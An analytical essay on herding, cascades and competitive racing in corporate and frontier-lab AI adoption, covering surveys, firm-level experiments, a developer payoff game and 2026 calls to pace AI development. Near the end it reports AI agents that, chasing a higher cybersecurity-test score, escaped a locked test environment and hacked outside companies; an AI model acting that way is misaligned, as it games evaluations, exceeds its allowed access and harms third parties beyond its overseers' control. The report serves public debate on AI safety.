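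MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* reports that when the press linked a company's name to a fashionable technology 1% more often, its score in a list of America's most admired companies rose by 0.52% the next year, even if the company had not invested in the technology. The estimated effect of actual investment was implausibly large, at 0.66 points for every $1 million on a scale from 1 to 10. At that rate, $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale to the top. The estimate therefore cannot hold for the budgets of large companies, though the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

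Companies that did invest in fashionable technology performed worse in the short term and better in the long term. The weaker early results could come from poor choices, or from the cost of learning a new system that later proved worthwhile. The later gains suggest that many followers were not simply wrong to invest. However, an executive whose pay and reputation improve in the first year has a reason to invest whether or not the later gains arrive.

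Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, found much the same for management techniques such as teamwork and quality programmes. Companies associated with these techniques were more admired and paid their chief executives more, but did not earn higher profits.

Fashions can also start from a real need. Abrahamson (1996) argues that social pressure alone shapes clothing fashions, whereas managers also adopt new techniques because the economy or technology has changed and their companies are falling short. Popularity still has its own influence, and in another article Wang argues that companies adopt a technology more when it is more popular in public discussion. Press coverage of AI probably prompts some adoption, but much of that coverage exists because the technology has improved.

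Some followers suffered lasting losses. *Informational Cascades in IT Adoption* describes how Qwest, Global Crossing, WorldCom and others raced to build fibre-optic networks across the United States in the late 1990s. Together they built far more capacity than customers wanted. Each additional network lowered the return on all the others, so the companies would have been better off if fewer had followed. By contrast, when a system becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, latecomers do well to join the majority even if it chose the inferior system, so a mistaken choice can last much longer.

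### What executives and directors report

Several recent surveys suggest that executives fear being left behind on AI. Companies that sell AI, equipment or advice paid for most of these surveys, and press coverage often overstates the results.

IBM, which sells AI software and consulting, surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 2025. Mousicos (2025), in *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM*, reports that 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind had led them to invest in "some technology" before they knew how it would affect their business. The headline goes further than the survey result. A chief executive who had done this for a single product could truthfully agree, so the figure does not show how much AI spending comes from fear. The chief executives also said that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return and that 16% had spread company-wide.

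Cisco surveyed 2,500 chief executives in 23 countries. Davison (2026) reports in *CEOs want to ramp up their AI spending as FOMO kicks on* that 67% worried they were investing too little in AI, up from 57% a year earlier, and 64% considered adoption mandatory for a modern business. Chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point rise in samples this large. Over the same year, the proportion who said their limited understanding of AI got in the way of informed decisions fell from 74% to 43%. If those answers are reliable, lack of understanding is probably not the only source of the worry. Cisco has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells the networking equipment that AI systems run on and the executives' top priority was upgrading infrastructure.

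Directors seem more concerned about waste. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* asked roughly 600 directors of American public companies to choose up to three AI risks that most concerned them as overseers. Cybersecurity, data privacy and intellectual property came first, with 69%, and 44% chose "significant investment without clear returns". This is consistent with Cisco's result, because a company can spend too little on AI overall and still waste much of what it spends. The two groups may also see the risks differently, though in BCG's survey it was the chief executives who thought their boards were rushing.

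PwC, which sells advice to boards, also asked directors to pick up to three skills a board needed to strengthen, and 71% picked AI. Only 27% said specialised expertise, such as in AI or cybersecurity, was very important in choosing the next director, while 81% said this of a good fit with the board's culture. A board with little expertise of its own has weak private information, so according to cascade theory it should be quick to follow others. If it also picks new directors for their fit, it may rarely hear from anyone who disagrees.

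The Conference Board, a business research organisation, surveyed 775 leaders and interviewed 20. Sugue (2026) reports in *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* that 37% described ownership of AI-related leadership decisions as inconsistent or unclear. Where companies had integrated AI deeply, 85% reported clear ownership or formal governance, compared with 26% at companies still exploring it. Companies may set up governance as their use of AI grows, or clear governance may make AI easier to adopt. In either case, it is least clear who could say no to adopting AI at companies still exploring it, where a competitor's example is likely to matter most.

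These surveys can also spread the fear they measure. A director who reads that two thirds of chief executives worry about investing too little may take this as a sign that AI is more valuable than she thought. But many of those chief executives may have formed their opinions from similar headlines. A survey answer is even weaker evidence of AI's value than a company's decision to adopt it, because answering commits the company to nothing.

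### Fear and private information

A company that fears falling behind may be right, and acting on that fear is not necessarily herding. IBM's question comes closer to measuring herding because it is about investing before knowing the value. But a company that does not know whether AI will help is not ignoring its own information, because it has no evidence against AI.

For example, an insurer might estimate a 25% chance that a $1 million pilot will lead to a system worth $6 million. The pilot is worth $1.5 million on average, more than it costs, so the insurer should run it even though it will probably fail. A quarter of such pilots would succeed, the same proportion that chief executives surveyed by IBM reported for their AI initiatives. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that companies are rushing.

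But if a small test of its own lowers the insurer's estimate to 10%, the pilot is worth only $600,000 on average and the insurer should drop it. If it goes ahead because its competitors have, it is acting against its own information. This could still be sensible if their decisions revealed something that its test missed, or if it would lose customers by waiting. To identify such cases, a survey would have to ask what the company's own tests had found and what it would have done if its competitors had held back. None of these surveys reports answers to those questions. Experiments that told some managers how many of their competitors used AI come closer to answering them.

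### The case that large firms are too slow

Some board advisers think that the usual mistake is delay. Ryan McManus, who heads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors, makes this case in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He attributes some of the delay to a shortage of people who know how to use AI, and some to caution or self-protection, and warns that competitors will not wait. He limits the argument to companies outside the leading AI developers, so one could accept it and still think that those developers release new models too fast. McManus runs a firm that advises boards on AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

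Measured adoption is much lower than the surveys might suggest. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used the annual reports that companies must file with the US securities regulator, where false statements carry legal penalties. They had a language model score each company on the paragraphs that mentioned AI, from 1 (no sign of current adoption) to 5 (AI at the core of its strategy and deeply embedded in its operations). In 2025, 11% scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. About 18% scored 1. In 2022, 5% had scored 4 or 5.

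About two thirds of the companies with deep integration were technology companies. Among software and services companies, 77% scored 4 or 5, compared with about 8% of banks and 9% of insurers. More than half of energy companies showed no sign of adoption.

The scores probably understate how many companies use AI. Fiserv, a payments company, wrote that it used AI for customer service, analysis and fraud prevention, but got a 3 because it did not stress the financial effects. A score of 3 is labeled "pilot", but it includes systems that companies use every day. An annual report may also omit uses that managers consider routine. Still, across industries, the scores had a correlation of 0.76 with a government survey and 0.87 with companies' payments for AI products in 2025. The government survey found in April 2026 that 19.8% of American businesses of all sizes had used AI in some part of their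 work in the previous two weeks.

Low adoption does not rule out herding. About 85% of banks scored 3, which resembles the cascade in which every firm settles on the middle option. But banks may also score alike because they have similar businesses and answer to similar regulators. A bank may start a pilot because it fears falling behind, then go no further because it fears an expensive mistake. If so, the surveys that find widespread worry and the reports that show little deep adoption could both be accurate.

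Low adoption does not show that companies are too slow, either. Yu and colleagues list several reasons to adopt AI gradually: building a system is expensive, general-purpose models may not yet be accurate enough for a particular task, and companies have to reorganise work before they gain much. They also cite Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for slow adoption. But the first two reasons weaken as models improve, and models have improved quickly since the companies wrote their 2025 reports.

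Profits give some support to both patience and speed. Between 2016 and 2025, technology companies that scored 1 had an average profit margin of 14.4%, compared with 12.4% for those that scored 3 and 17.4% for those that scored 5. This looks like the pattern Wang found with earlier technologies, in which followers lost at first and gained later. A company that gives up halfway might bear the costs without the benefits. However, Yu and colleagues compared different companies, and the more profitable ones may have been better able to afford deep adoption. Revenue per employee did not rise consistently with adoption.

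McManus himself describes a company that moved too fast. Ford installed 900 AI inspection cameras, along with automated quality systems meant to replace experienced engineers. The systems did not perform as Ford had hoped, and it lost time and money. Ford then rehired experienced engineers to train the systems and mentor younger staff, and it returned to the top of a widely followed vehicle quality ranking. McManus takes this as a lesson in how to adopt AI, but the recovery depended on Ford still being able to rehire people it had intended to replace.

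## Experiments that told firms how many competitors use AI

To match its competitors, a firm needs some idea of what they are doing, and most managers have only a rough idea. In three experiments, economists told randomly chosen managers how many similar firms used AI, then compared their firms' plans or later behaviour with those of firms whose managers were not told.

Baumann and colleagues added their questions to a survey on access to finance run by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission. Interviewers questioned senior executives, mostly by telephone, between 19 November and 15 December 2025, according to the trial's registration, *Innovation Across Borders*. Cullen and colleagues used the Bank of Italy's annual survey of firms with at least 20 employees. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) used a large German survey and followed the firms over time.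 Menkhoff (2024) set out the design before the fieldwork in *Firms' AI Adoption*. One group of German firms would hear nothing, another would hear about studies in which generative AI raised productivity, and a third would hear how many firms in their industry used AI.

| | Firms | When | What some firms heard | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 3,316 in twelve EU countries | Late 2025 | Share of similar firms that had invested in AI by June 2025, at home and in Germany, France and Italy | Share of the next year's investment planned for AI |
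| Cullen and colleagues | About 3,080 in Italy | February to May 2025 | Share of similar firms that used AI or robots, or planned to by the end of 2024 | Plans to use AI or robots by 2027 |
| Menkhoff | About 6,000 planned, in Germany | June 2024 | AI use in the firm's industry a year earlier, or studies of productivity | Beliefs about AI's productivity, prices, and AI use a year later |

The researchers excluded firms that skipped at least one of the main questions, which were about a third of the 5,067 firms in the European survey and about 900 of the 3,983 in Italy. If firms with little interest in AI skipped more often, the results describe the more interested ones. More than half of the European firms had fewer than 15 employees.

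### Firms guess too low

On average, the European firms guessed that about 16% of similar firms in their country had invested in AI, 14 percentage points below the figure from the earlier survey. (The ECB's summary of the study puts the gap at more than 20 points, but the averages in the study fit 14 better.) The firms' guesses for Germany, France and Italy were about 7 points too low. Firms in every country believed that these three large economies invested more than their own country did, although six of the twelve countries were above the three-country average.

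In Italy, 93% of the firms that had not seen the true figure guessed at least 2.5 percentage points too low, and the average guess was 24.6 points too low. Part of that gap may come from the wording, because firms were asked how many competitors currently used AI or robots, while the figure also counted firms that had planned to start by the end of 2024. Cullen and colleagues argue that the figure is, if anything, slightly too low, since adoption probably kept growing in early 2025. But any firms that didn't carry out their plans would have made the figure too high. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that in the third quarter of 2023, American businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%.

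The "true" figures are estimates that Baumann and colleagues calculated for 96 combinations of country, sector and firm size, with an average of 56 firms in each and as few as three in one. A group of 56 firms gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. These errors should mostly cancel out across thousands of firms and have little effect on the average gap, but some firms received a misleading number.

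These low guesses are surprising, given the surveys in which most chief executives feared falling behind. They also conflict with the idea that firms overestimate adoption because they hear about adopters and not about firms that declined. One explanation, from Cullen and colleagues, is that beliefs go out of date quickly when a technology spreads fast. In Germany, the share of firms using AI rose from 13.3% to 27% in a year, according to ifo's *More Companies in Germany Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so a manager who relied on the previous year's figure would have guessed about half the current rate. The year-old rates in Menkhoff's experiment were out of date for the same reason.

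Firm size may explain some of the rest. The executives who report fear mostly run large companies and read about other large companies. A building firm with twelve employees that uses a chatbot to write quotes doesn't issue a press release about it, and neither do its competitors. Publicity could therefore exaggerate how well AI works and still leave small firms underestimating how many others use it.

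### What firms planned after hearing the figures

In the European experiment, firms that heard the figures planned to put 10.13% of the next year's investment into AI, compared with 8.33% for firms that did not. For a firm that invests €100,000 a year, the difference is €1,800.

The firms gave about one third of the weight to the number they heard and two thirds to their own guess. A firm that had guessed 10% and heard 30% would have revised its estimate to about 17%. After hearing the figures, the average firm expected 27.9% of its domestic competitors to invest over the coming year, up from 23.6%.

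Firms that had guessed competitors' AI use about right barely changed their plans when told the actual figure, and those that had guessed too high lowered theirs. This is what we would expect if managers were responding to the figure itself. If merely hearing about AI from an official interviewer had led managers to report bigger budgets, these firms would probably have raised theirs too. The results do not entirely rule out politeness, because a manager who has just learned that competitors are ahead may be embarrassed to report a small budget.

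Italian firms also raised their estimate of the share of competitors that would use AI or robots by 2027, from 19.3% to 27.4%. Among firms that heard the figure, 44.3% planned to use robots by then, compared with 37.6% of the others. Plans for AI hardly differed. The share planning to use it was 2.1 points higher for predictive AI and 0.2 points lower for generative AI, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

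Judging by the uncertainty in the Italian experiment's results, a difference in AI plans had to be fairly large, about 6 points, to be statistically significant. The 90% confidence intervals run up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI, so the true effect on AI could be nearly as large as the one on robots. With three technologies tested, chance alone would produce at least one difference as significant as the one for robots about 8% of the time. But the effect on robots also grew with the size of a firm's error, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

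The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Cullen and colleagues asked whether firms would use AI, while Baumann and colleagues asked how much they would spend on it. When Baumann and colleagues tested whether firms planned to invest in AI at all, they found no significant effect either, though their estimate was imprecise. Around three quarters of the firms that were told nothing about competitors already planned to invest. News about competitors may therefore lead firms that already want AI to budget more for it without persuading the rest to start.

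The Italian message also gave a single figure for AI and robots combined. Larger metal and engineering firms were told that 59% of similar firms used AI or robots, and robots were common enough in their industry that many managers may have thought mainly of robots. Cullen and colleagues offer a different explanation. Most firms that use AI are still experimenting with it, while those with robots tend to use them extensively, so a competitor's robots may seem a more urgent threat.

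Another problem in Italy was that about 95% of the firms could return to earlier questions, so managers could correct their guesses after reading the true figure. Some did. Guesses in the informed group were closer to the truth than those in the other group, and an unusually large number matched the figure exactly. Cullen and colleagues found no sign of this among the few firms that an interviewer had visited in person.

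To deal with the edited answers, the researchers replaced firms' guesses with predictions based on each firm's industry, size, investment and current use of technology, using a formula fitted only to firms that had not seen the figure. The formula accounts for about 28% of the variation in guesses, so the predictions are noisy and the estimated effects are probably too small. The edited answers matter for estimates that depend on how wrong each firm was, but they cannot have distorted the comparison between 37.6% and 44.3%, which doesn't use the guesses.

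Cullen and colleagues also found that, among firms that heard nothing, those that expected more of their competitors to use advanced technology were more likely to plan to use AI themselves. But raising firms' expectations did not measurably change their AI plans. The correlation may therefore be spurious herding, in which firms make similar plans because of circumstances their industry shares, not because they follow their competitors.

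### Estimating the effect of one belief

The European message gave each firm one number for its own country and one for Germany, France and Italy, and it raised expectations about both. To find out which affected firms' plans, Baumann and colleagues used two-stage least squares. The first stage estimates how far the message shifted each firm's expectations, and the second estimates how plans changed with that shift, ignoring differences in expectations that existed for other reasons.

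Suppose two similar firms both guess that 10% of their competitors have invested in AI, and only one is told that the true figure is 30%. That firm then expects 7 more in every 100 competitors to invest over the next year than the other does, and it plans to put 4 percentage points more of its own investment into AI. Dividing 4 by 7 gives an effect of about 0.57 percentage points for each additional 1 in 100 competitors expected to invest. The full calculation combines many such comparisons across firms whose guesses were wrong by different amounts. Some firms were wrong mainly about their own country and others mainly about the three large economies, so the researchers could estimate the two effects separately.

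A firm's own planned AI share rose by 0.570 points (95% range about 0.24 to 0.90) for each extra point in the share of domestic competitors it expected to invest in AI. The estimate for foreign competitors was −0.224 and not statistically significant.

The domestic and foreign estimates need to be read together. The message raised firms' expectations about domestic competitors by 4.3 points and about foreign ones by 3.3 points. Multiplying each increase by its estimate gives 2.45 − 0.74, or about 1.7 points, close to the 1.8-point rise the researchers observed. If foreign competitors had no effect, the domestic estimate would have to be lower, at around 0.42, to match that rise. Firms did use foreign news to forecast what domestic competitors would do, so that news may still have influenced them indirectly.

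The method assumes that firms with larger errors responded more only because the message shifted their beliefs more. This assumption could be wrong if the firms that knew least about their competitors also had the most room to increase their AI budgets, and so were easier to persuade. The estimate is also unreliable if the message affects beliefs only weakly. The European estimate scores about 12 on a test of this, narrowly above the usual minimum of 10.

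Baumann and colleagues interpret their result as a strategic complementarity, meaning that one firm gains more from an action when other firms take it too. Such complementarities can be self-reinforcing, since each firm's investment encourages others to invest. But the 0.570 estimate does not establish that AI spending reinforces itself in this way. Firms heard how many competitors had invested anything at all, and responded mainly by planning to spend more. A firm that raises its AI share from 8% to 10% was already counted as an investor, so its extra spending would not change the number its competitors hear.

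The Italian estimate for robots is more relevant to a spiral because it concerns whether firms adopt. Each extra percentage point of expected adoption by competitors raised a firm's chance of planning to use robots by 0.704 points. If every firm responded this way and saw every change, ten new adopters would eventually lead to 24 more. In practice the effect would be much weaker, because firms that underestimate their competitors' adoption by 25 points are missing most of the changes.

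### From plans to actions

A manager who tells an interviewer that the AI budget will rise doesn't have to spend the money. TechInformed's report gives some reason to think that firms' stated expectations have become more reliable. In the last quarter of 2025, slightly more than a fifth of American businesses expected to be using AI six months later, and about 21% were. However, these are national averages, and plans that a manager revises a minute after hearing a statistic may be less firm than ordinary ones.

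Cullen and colleagues intended to question some of the Italian firms again after a year to see what the firms had done, according to the trial's registration, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*. The February 2026 version of their paper reports only the firms' plans.

Menkhoff did measure whether firms later adopted AI. Learning about either the productivity studies or the industry's adoption rate raised managers' beliefs about how much AI could improve productivity. A year later, firms whose managers had become more optimistic were more likely to have adopted AI, provided that the person answering the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. That condition is plausible, because information can hardly change a firm's behaviour if the employee who receives it cannot act on it. But the public part of the registration does not mention splitting firms by authority, and comparing enough subgroups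 will sometimes produce an effect by chance.

The managers became more optimistic but no less uncertain. In the simplest models of learning, new evidence should both shift a person's estimate and make them more certain. The managers may have been surprised enough by the information to doubt what they thought they knew, or they may have concluded that AI's benefits vary widely between firms. A manager who is more hopeful but just as unsure has a good reason to run a pilot, so later adoption could reflect more testing as well as more confidence.

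### Learning or competition?

If competition drives firms' responses to their competitors, the response should be stronger where rivalry is stronger. Baumann and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for different groups of firms. A one-point increase in expected competitor investment raised planned AI spending by 0.803 points in markets with many competitors and by 0.418 points in more concentrated ones. The effect was 0.835 among firms with lower sales and 0.430 among those with higher sales, and it was also larger for firms that exported less.

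These differences are weak evidence, because each is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. For several of the groups, the message also moved beliefs too little for the method to work well. The simpler results are more informative. For every point by which a firm had underestimated its domestic competitors, hearing the figure raised its planned AI share by nearly the same amount in less concentrated markets (0.144 points) as in more concentrated ones (0.135 points). The estimates of 0.803 and 0.418 differ much more because the message shifted expectations only about half as much in the less concentrated markets, and the method divides by that shift.

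In Italy, by contrast, the effect on plans for robots was somewhat larger in concentrated markets and among firms with high profit margins, though again not significantly so. Cullen and colleagues conclude that competition cannot be the only cause. The stronger response to domestic competitors doesn't distinguish competition from learning, because both predict it. A Portuguese hotel competes mainly with other Portuguese hotels, and it also learns more from them because they have similar guests, staff and regulations.

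Menkhoff goes further by measuring beliefs about the technology itself. Managers who were told only adoption rates came to think AI was more productive, which is direct evidence of learning. The same information also led firms that already used AI to cut their prices, which learning that AI is more productive does not obviously explain. A translation agency that uses AI might have kept its prices up because it believed that few competitors could match its costs. If it learned that many of them also use AI, it would expect them to undercut it and would lower its own prices first.

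Such price cuts would put pressure on firms that do not use AI, even if those firms learned nothing about the technology. Yet firms that had not adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business after hearing how many competitors had, when a threat should have made them more pessimistic. They may have taken the news as a sign that they too would soon benefit from AI. Competitive pressure and learning about the technology therefore both seem to play a role, but none of the three experiments can measure how much of the response each accounts for.

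### Did these firms herd?

Most of the firms had underestimated how many competitors used AI, so the message corrected a mistake. Raising a budget in response to better information is not, by itself, herding. Baumann and colleagues and Cullen and colleagues suggest that low guesses cause firms to invest too little in AI. That conclusion holds only if the extra investment is worthwhile, which neither study measured.

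About 28% of firms in the European survey had invested in AI, but that share is weak evidence that AI is worth adopting without a count of the firms that had tried it and given up. The firms learned neither that count nor how the investments had turned out. They still raised their investment plans, which would make sense if they mainly feared competition, or if they assumed that the other firms had just not invested yet, rather than tried AI and given up.

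A response this strong could also lead firms to overspend. If an exaggerated sales pitch convinced a firm that the share of its domestic competitors about to invest was 10 percentage points higher, the European estimate implies that the firm would raise its planned AI share by 5.7 points. Most errors in these surveys were underestimates, but in an industry where managers overestimate how many competitors are adopting AI, the same response would push spending above what accurate information would support. European firms that had guessed too high lowered their plans, which is some evidence that correcting errors can reduce planned investment as well as raise it.

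Baumann and colleagues came close to collecting the private information that a test for herding needs. Before telling firms how many competitors use AI, they asked those with little or no AI use what was holding them back. The two most common answers were that AI did not seem useful and that staff lacked the skills. A firm that said AI did not seem useful, then raised its AI budget after hearing about its competitors, would be a good candidate for herding, although its manager might have been giving an impression rather than the result of a trial.

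None of the three experiments measured safety. A firm could spend a larger AI budget on a system it has barely tested, or on the testing. The European survey recorded only the share of investment, not how soon a system would go into use or what checks would come first, so a firm could spend more on AI without deploying it any faster. The experiments also studied AI adoption by ordinary firms, which have dozens or thousands of competitors and can't observe most of them, whereas the leading AI developers have only a few close rivals and can see each new release within hours.

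## AI developers: imitation or a race

Few companies train the most advanced models, so one company's release directly changes what the others can expect to earn. If the first to release gains a lasting advantage, all of them may hurry even though none has copied another or misjudged the danger. Sharing information does much less to stop this kind of race than to stop a cascade.

### Why two well-informed developers both hurry

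Suppose developers A and B each have a new model ready, and each can release it now or test it for three months first. Customers will spend $10 billion on the two models and tend to stay with the one they try first. If A and B release at the same time, each earns $5 billion. If only one of them tests, it earns $2 billion and the other earns $8 billion.

Testing removes the danger. Each untested release has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs both companies $10 billion, perhaps because regulators then restrict the whole industry. An untested release by either company therefore costs each of them $1 billion on average. Both companies know all of these numbers. Their expected profits, in billions of dollars, are:

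| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | A 5, B 5 | A 1, B 7 |
| A releases now | A 7, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

If B tests, A earns $7 billion by releasing now and $5 billion by testing. If B releases now, A earns $3 billion by also releasing now and $1 billion by testing. A therefore releases now whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each earns $3 billion, but each would have earned $5 billion if both had tested, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Neither can earn more by changing only its own choice, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

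At a 10% chance of an accident, a developer that hurries gains $3 billion in sales and adds $1 billion to its own expected losses, so hurrying is profitable until the chance exceeds 30%. Suppose developer A estimates the chance at 5% from its private tests and developer B estimates it at 15%. If they shared their results and agreed on 10%, both would still release immediately.

If companies pooled their information, a mistaken cascade would end, because each would see how little evidence its rivals' choices were based on. A race would end only if the pooled evidence were alarming enough to outweigh the advantage of going first.

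### What more information and more rivals do

In some races, more information increases the risk of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

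A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

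s = μ / (e·n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The formula means that more rivals, more enmity or a smaller role for skill all reduce safety. The other two cases in the model are that each team knows only its own capability, and that everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
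| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety because it expects to lose otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close contests. If the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team and enmity is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, because above that level the second team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. At the same level of enmity, a leader that is 1 or more ahead can be completely safe.

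Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others. When the importance of skill (μ) is 10 and enmity between teams (e) is 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

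In this model, information about who is ahead does the harm. The teams already know how dangerous a given safety level is, so the result is not an argument against publishing safety findings. But a developer that publishes a new AI system's test scores often also reveals its progress. The model assumes a single winner and gives safety no commercial value, whereas real developers release several AI systems a year and can lose customers after an accident.

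### The chatbots of 2023 and shorter tests

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented a chatbot in its Bing search engine the next day. Google's promotional material for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and its parent company's shares fell almost 8% on 8 February. Microsoft limited the length of Bing conversations ten days after the launch because long ones had produced strange and hostile replies.

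Google had private information about chatbots before ChatGPT appeared, having announced one called LaMDA in 2021 and let a limited number of outsiders try it. Its change of plan after a rival moved looks like herding by Bikhchandani and Sharma's test. The cause is hard to identify, however, because either learning or competition would have led to a launch in early 2023. Google learned from ChatGPT's popularity that people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, and that popularity also threatened its search business.

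The Decoder wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and therefore relies more on automated evaluations, which experts supplement with "deep dives".

Either a race or better testing tools would shorten tests. In the first section's example, a three-month test found 60% of faults. A one-month test would be the better choice if it found more than 41% of them, because it would delay a safe product by two months less. To tell whether a race or better tools had shortened the tests, an outsider would need to know how many faults the shorter tests miss, but the reports cover only how long the tests take.

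### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In the same framework, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

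The reasoning behind it is partly sound, because a developer that holds back its own model prevents little harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's. But small steps add up when several developers reason this way. If five developers in turn each add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each can truthfully call its addition small, but together they have added five points. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team slightly reduces its precautions in response to the others until they reach an equilibrium that may be very dangerous.

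Anthropic had written a similar exception earlier. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces it through the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still took the policy as a firm promise to pause if Anthropic could not make its models safe enough.

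Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

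This reasoning fits a race rather than a cascade, in which Anthropic would have concluded from its rivals' speed that the danger was smaller than it had thought. Anthropic kept its existing protections and published a list of strict safeguards that it thinks the whole industry needs, but declined to promise all of them on its own. Under the old policy, it started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

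An appendix sets out these conditions, and it remains in the version that Anthropic issued in July 2026. Anthropic will delay a model as powerful as a top research team if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safeguards when it has strong evidence that all of them can show they have catastrophic risk under control. In the game between A and B, a promise to test if the other verifiably tests could lead both to the better outcome. The condition is harder to meet with more rivals. If each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of satisfying it, all five do so only about 33% of the time.

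Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's policy change but came to see it more favourably, because they had doubted that the company would ever really pause. They also think the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive measures. However, a published report that calls the risk too high while justifying deployment will not signal serious danger as credibly as a pause would have.

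### Saying the pace is too fast

During 2026 many people inside the laboratories publicly called for a slower pace. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the money to be made from AI as a "trap" that makes restraint very difficult (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It also reports that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

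A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the text. The signers wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which made the petition easier to sign.

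By a count on the day of publication, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed, but the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Fist and Khan later put the number of signers above 1,300.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Later that month, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and argued that companies should slow down so that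 work on safety could keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because he thought a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face incident could cause catastrophic damage.

People in a cascade come to believe that the crowd is probably right. These speakers see their rivals pressing ahead and think the collective pace is dangerous, but their companies keep up with it. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI concentrates on AI that can improve itself because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". In the same passage, he doubted that greatly accelerating the research was the right collective choice. OpenAI had released its flagship GPT-6 Astra days before. The two developers in the payoff table behave the same way when both release now. Staff at the AI companies have also pooled much of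 their information, since people from rival laboratories signed the same warning, but the competition continued.

In a pure race, however, no developer would slow down alone, yet two companies did. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July incident, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. In November, Anthropic also postponed training its next model. The payoff table can account for short pauses. If a two-week delay costs a developer $500 million in sales instead of $3 billion, a 5% chance of a $10 billion accident is enough to justify it. Justifying a pause long enough to give up the lead would take a much greater danger or an agreement with rivals.

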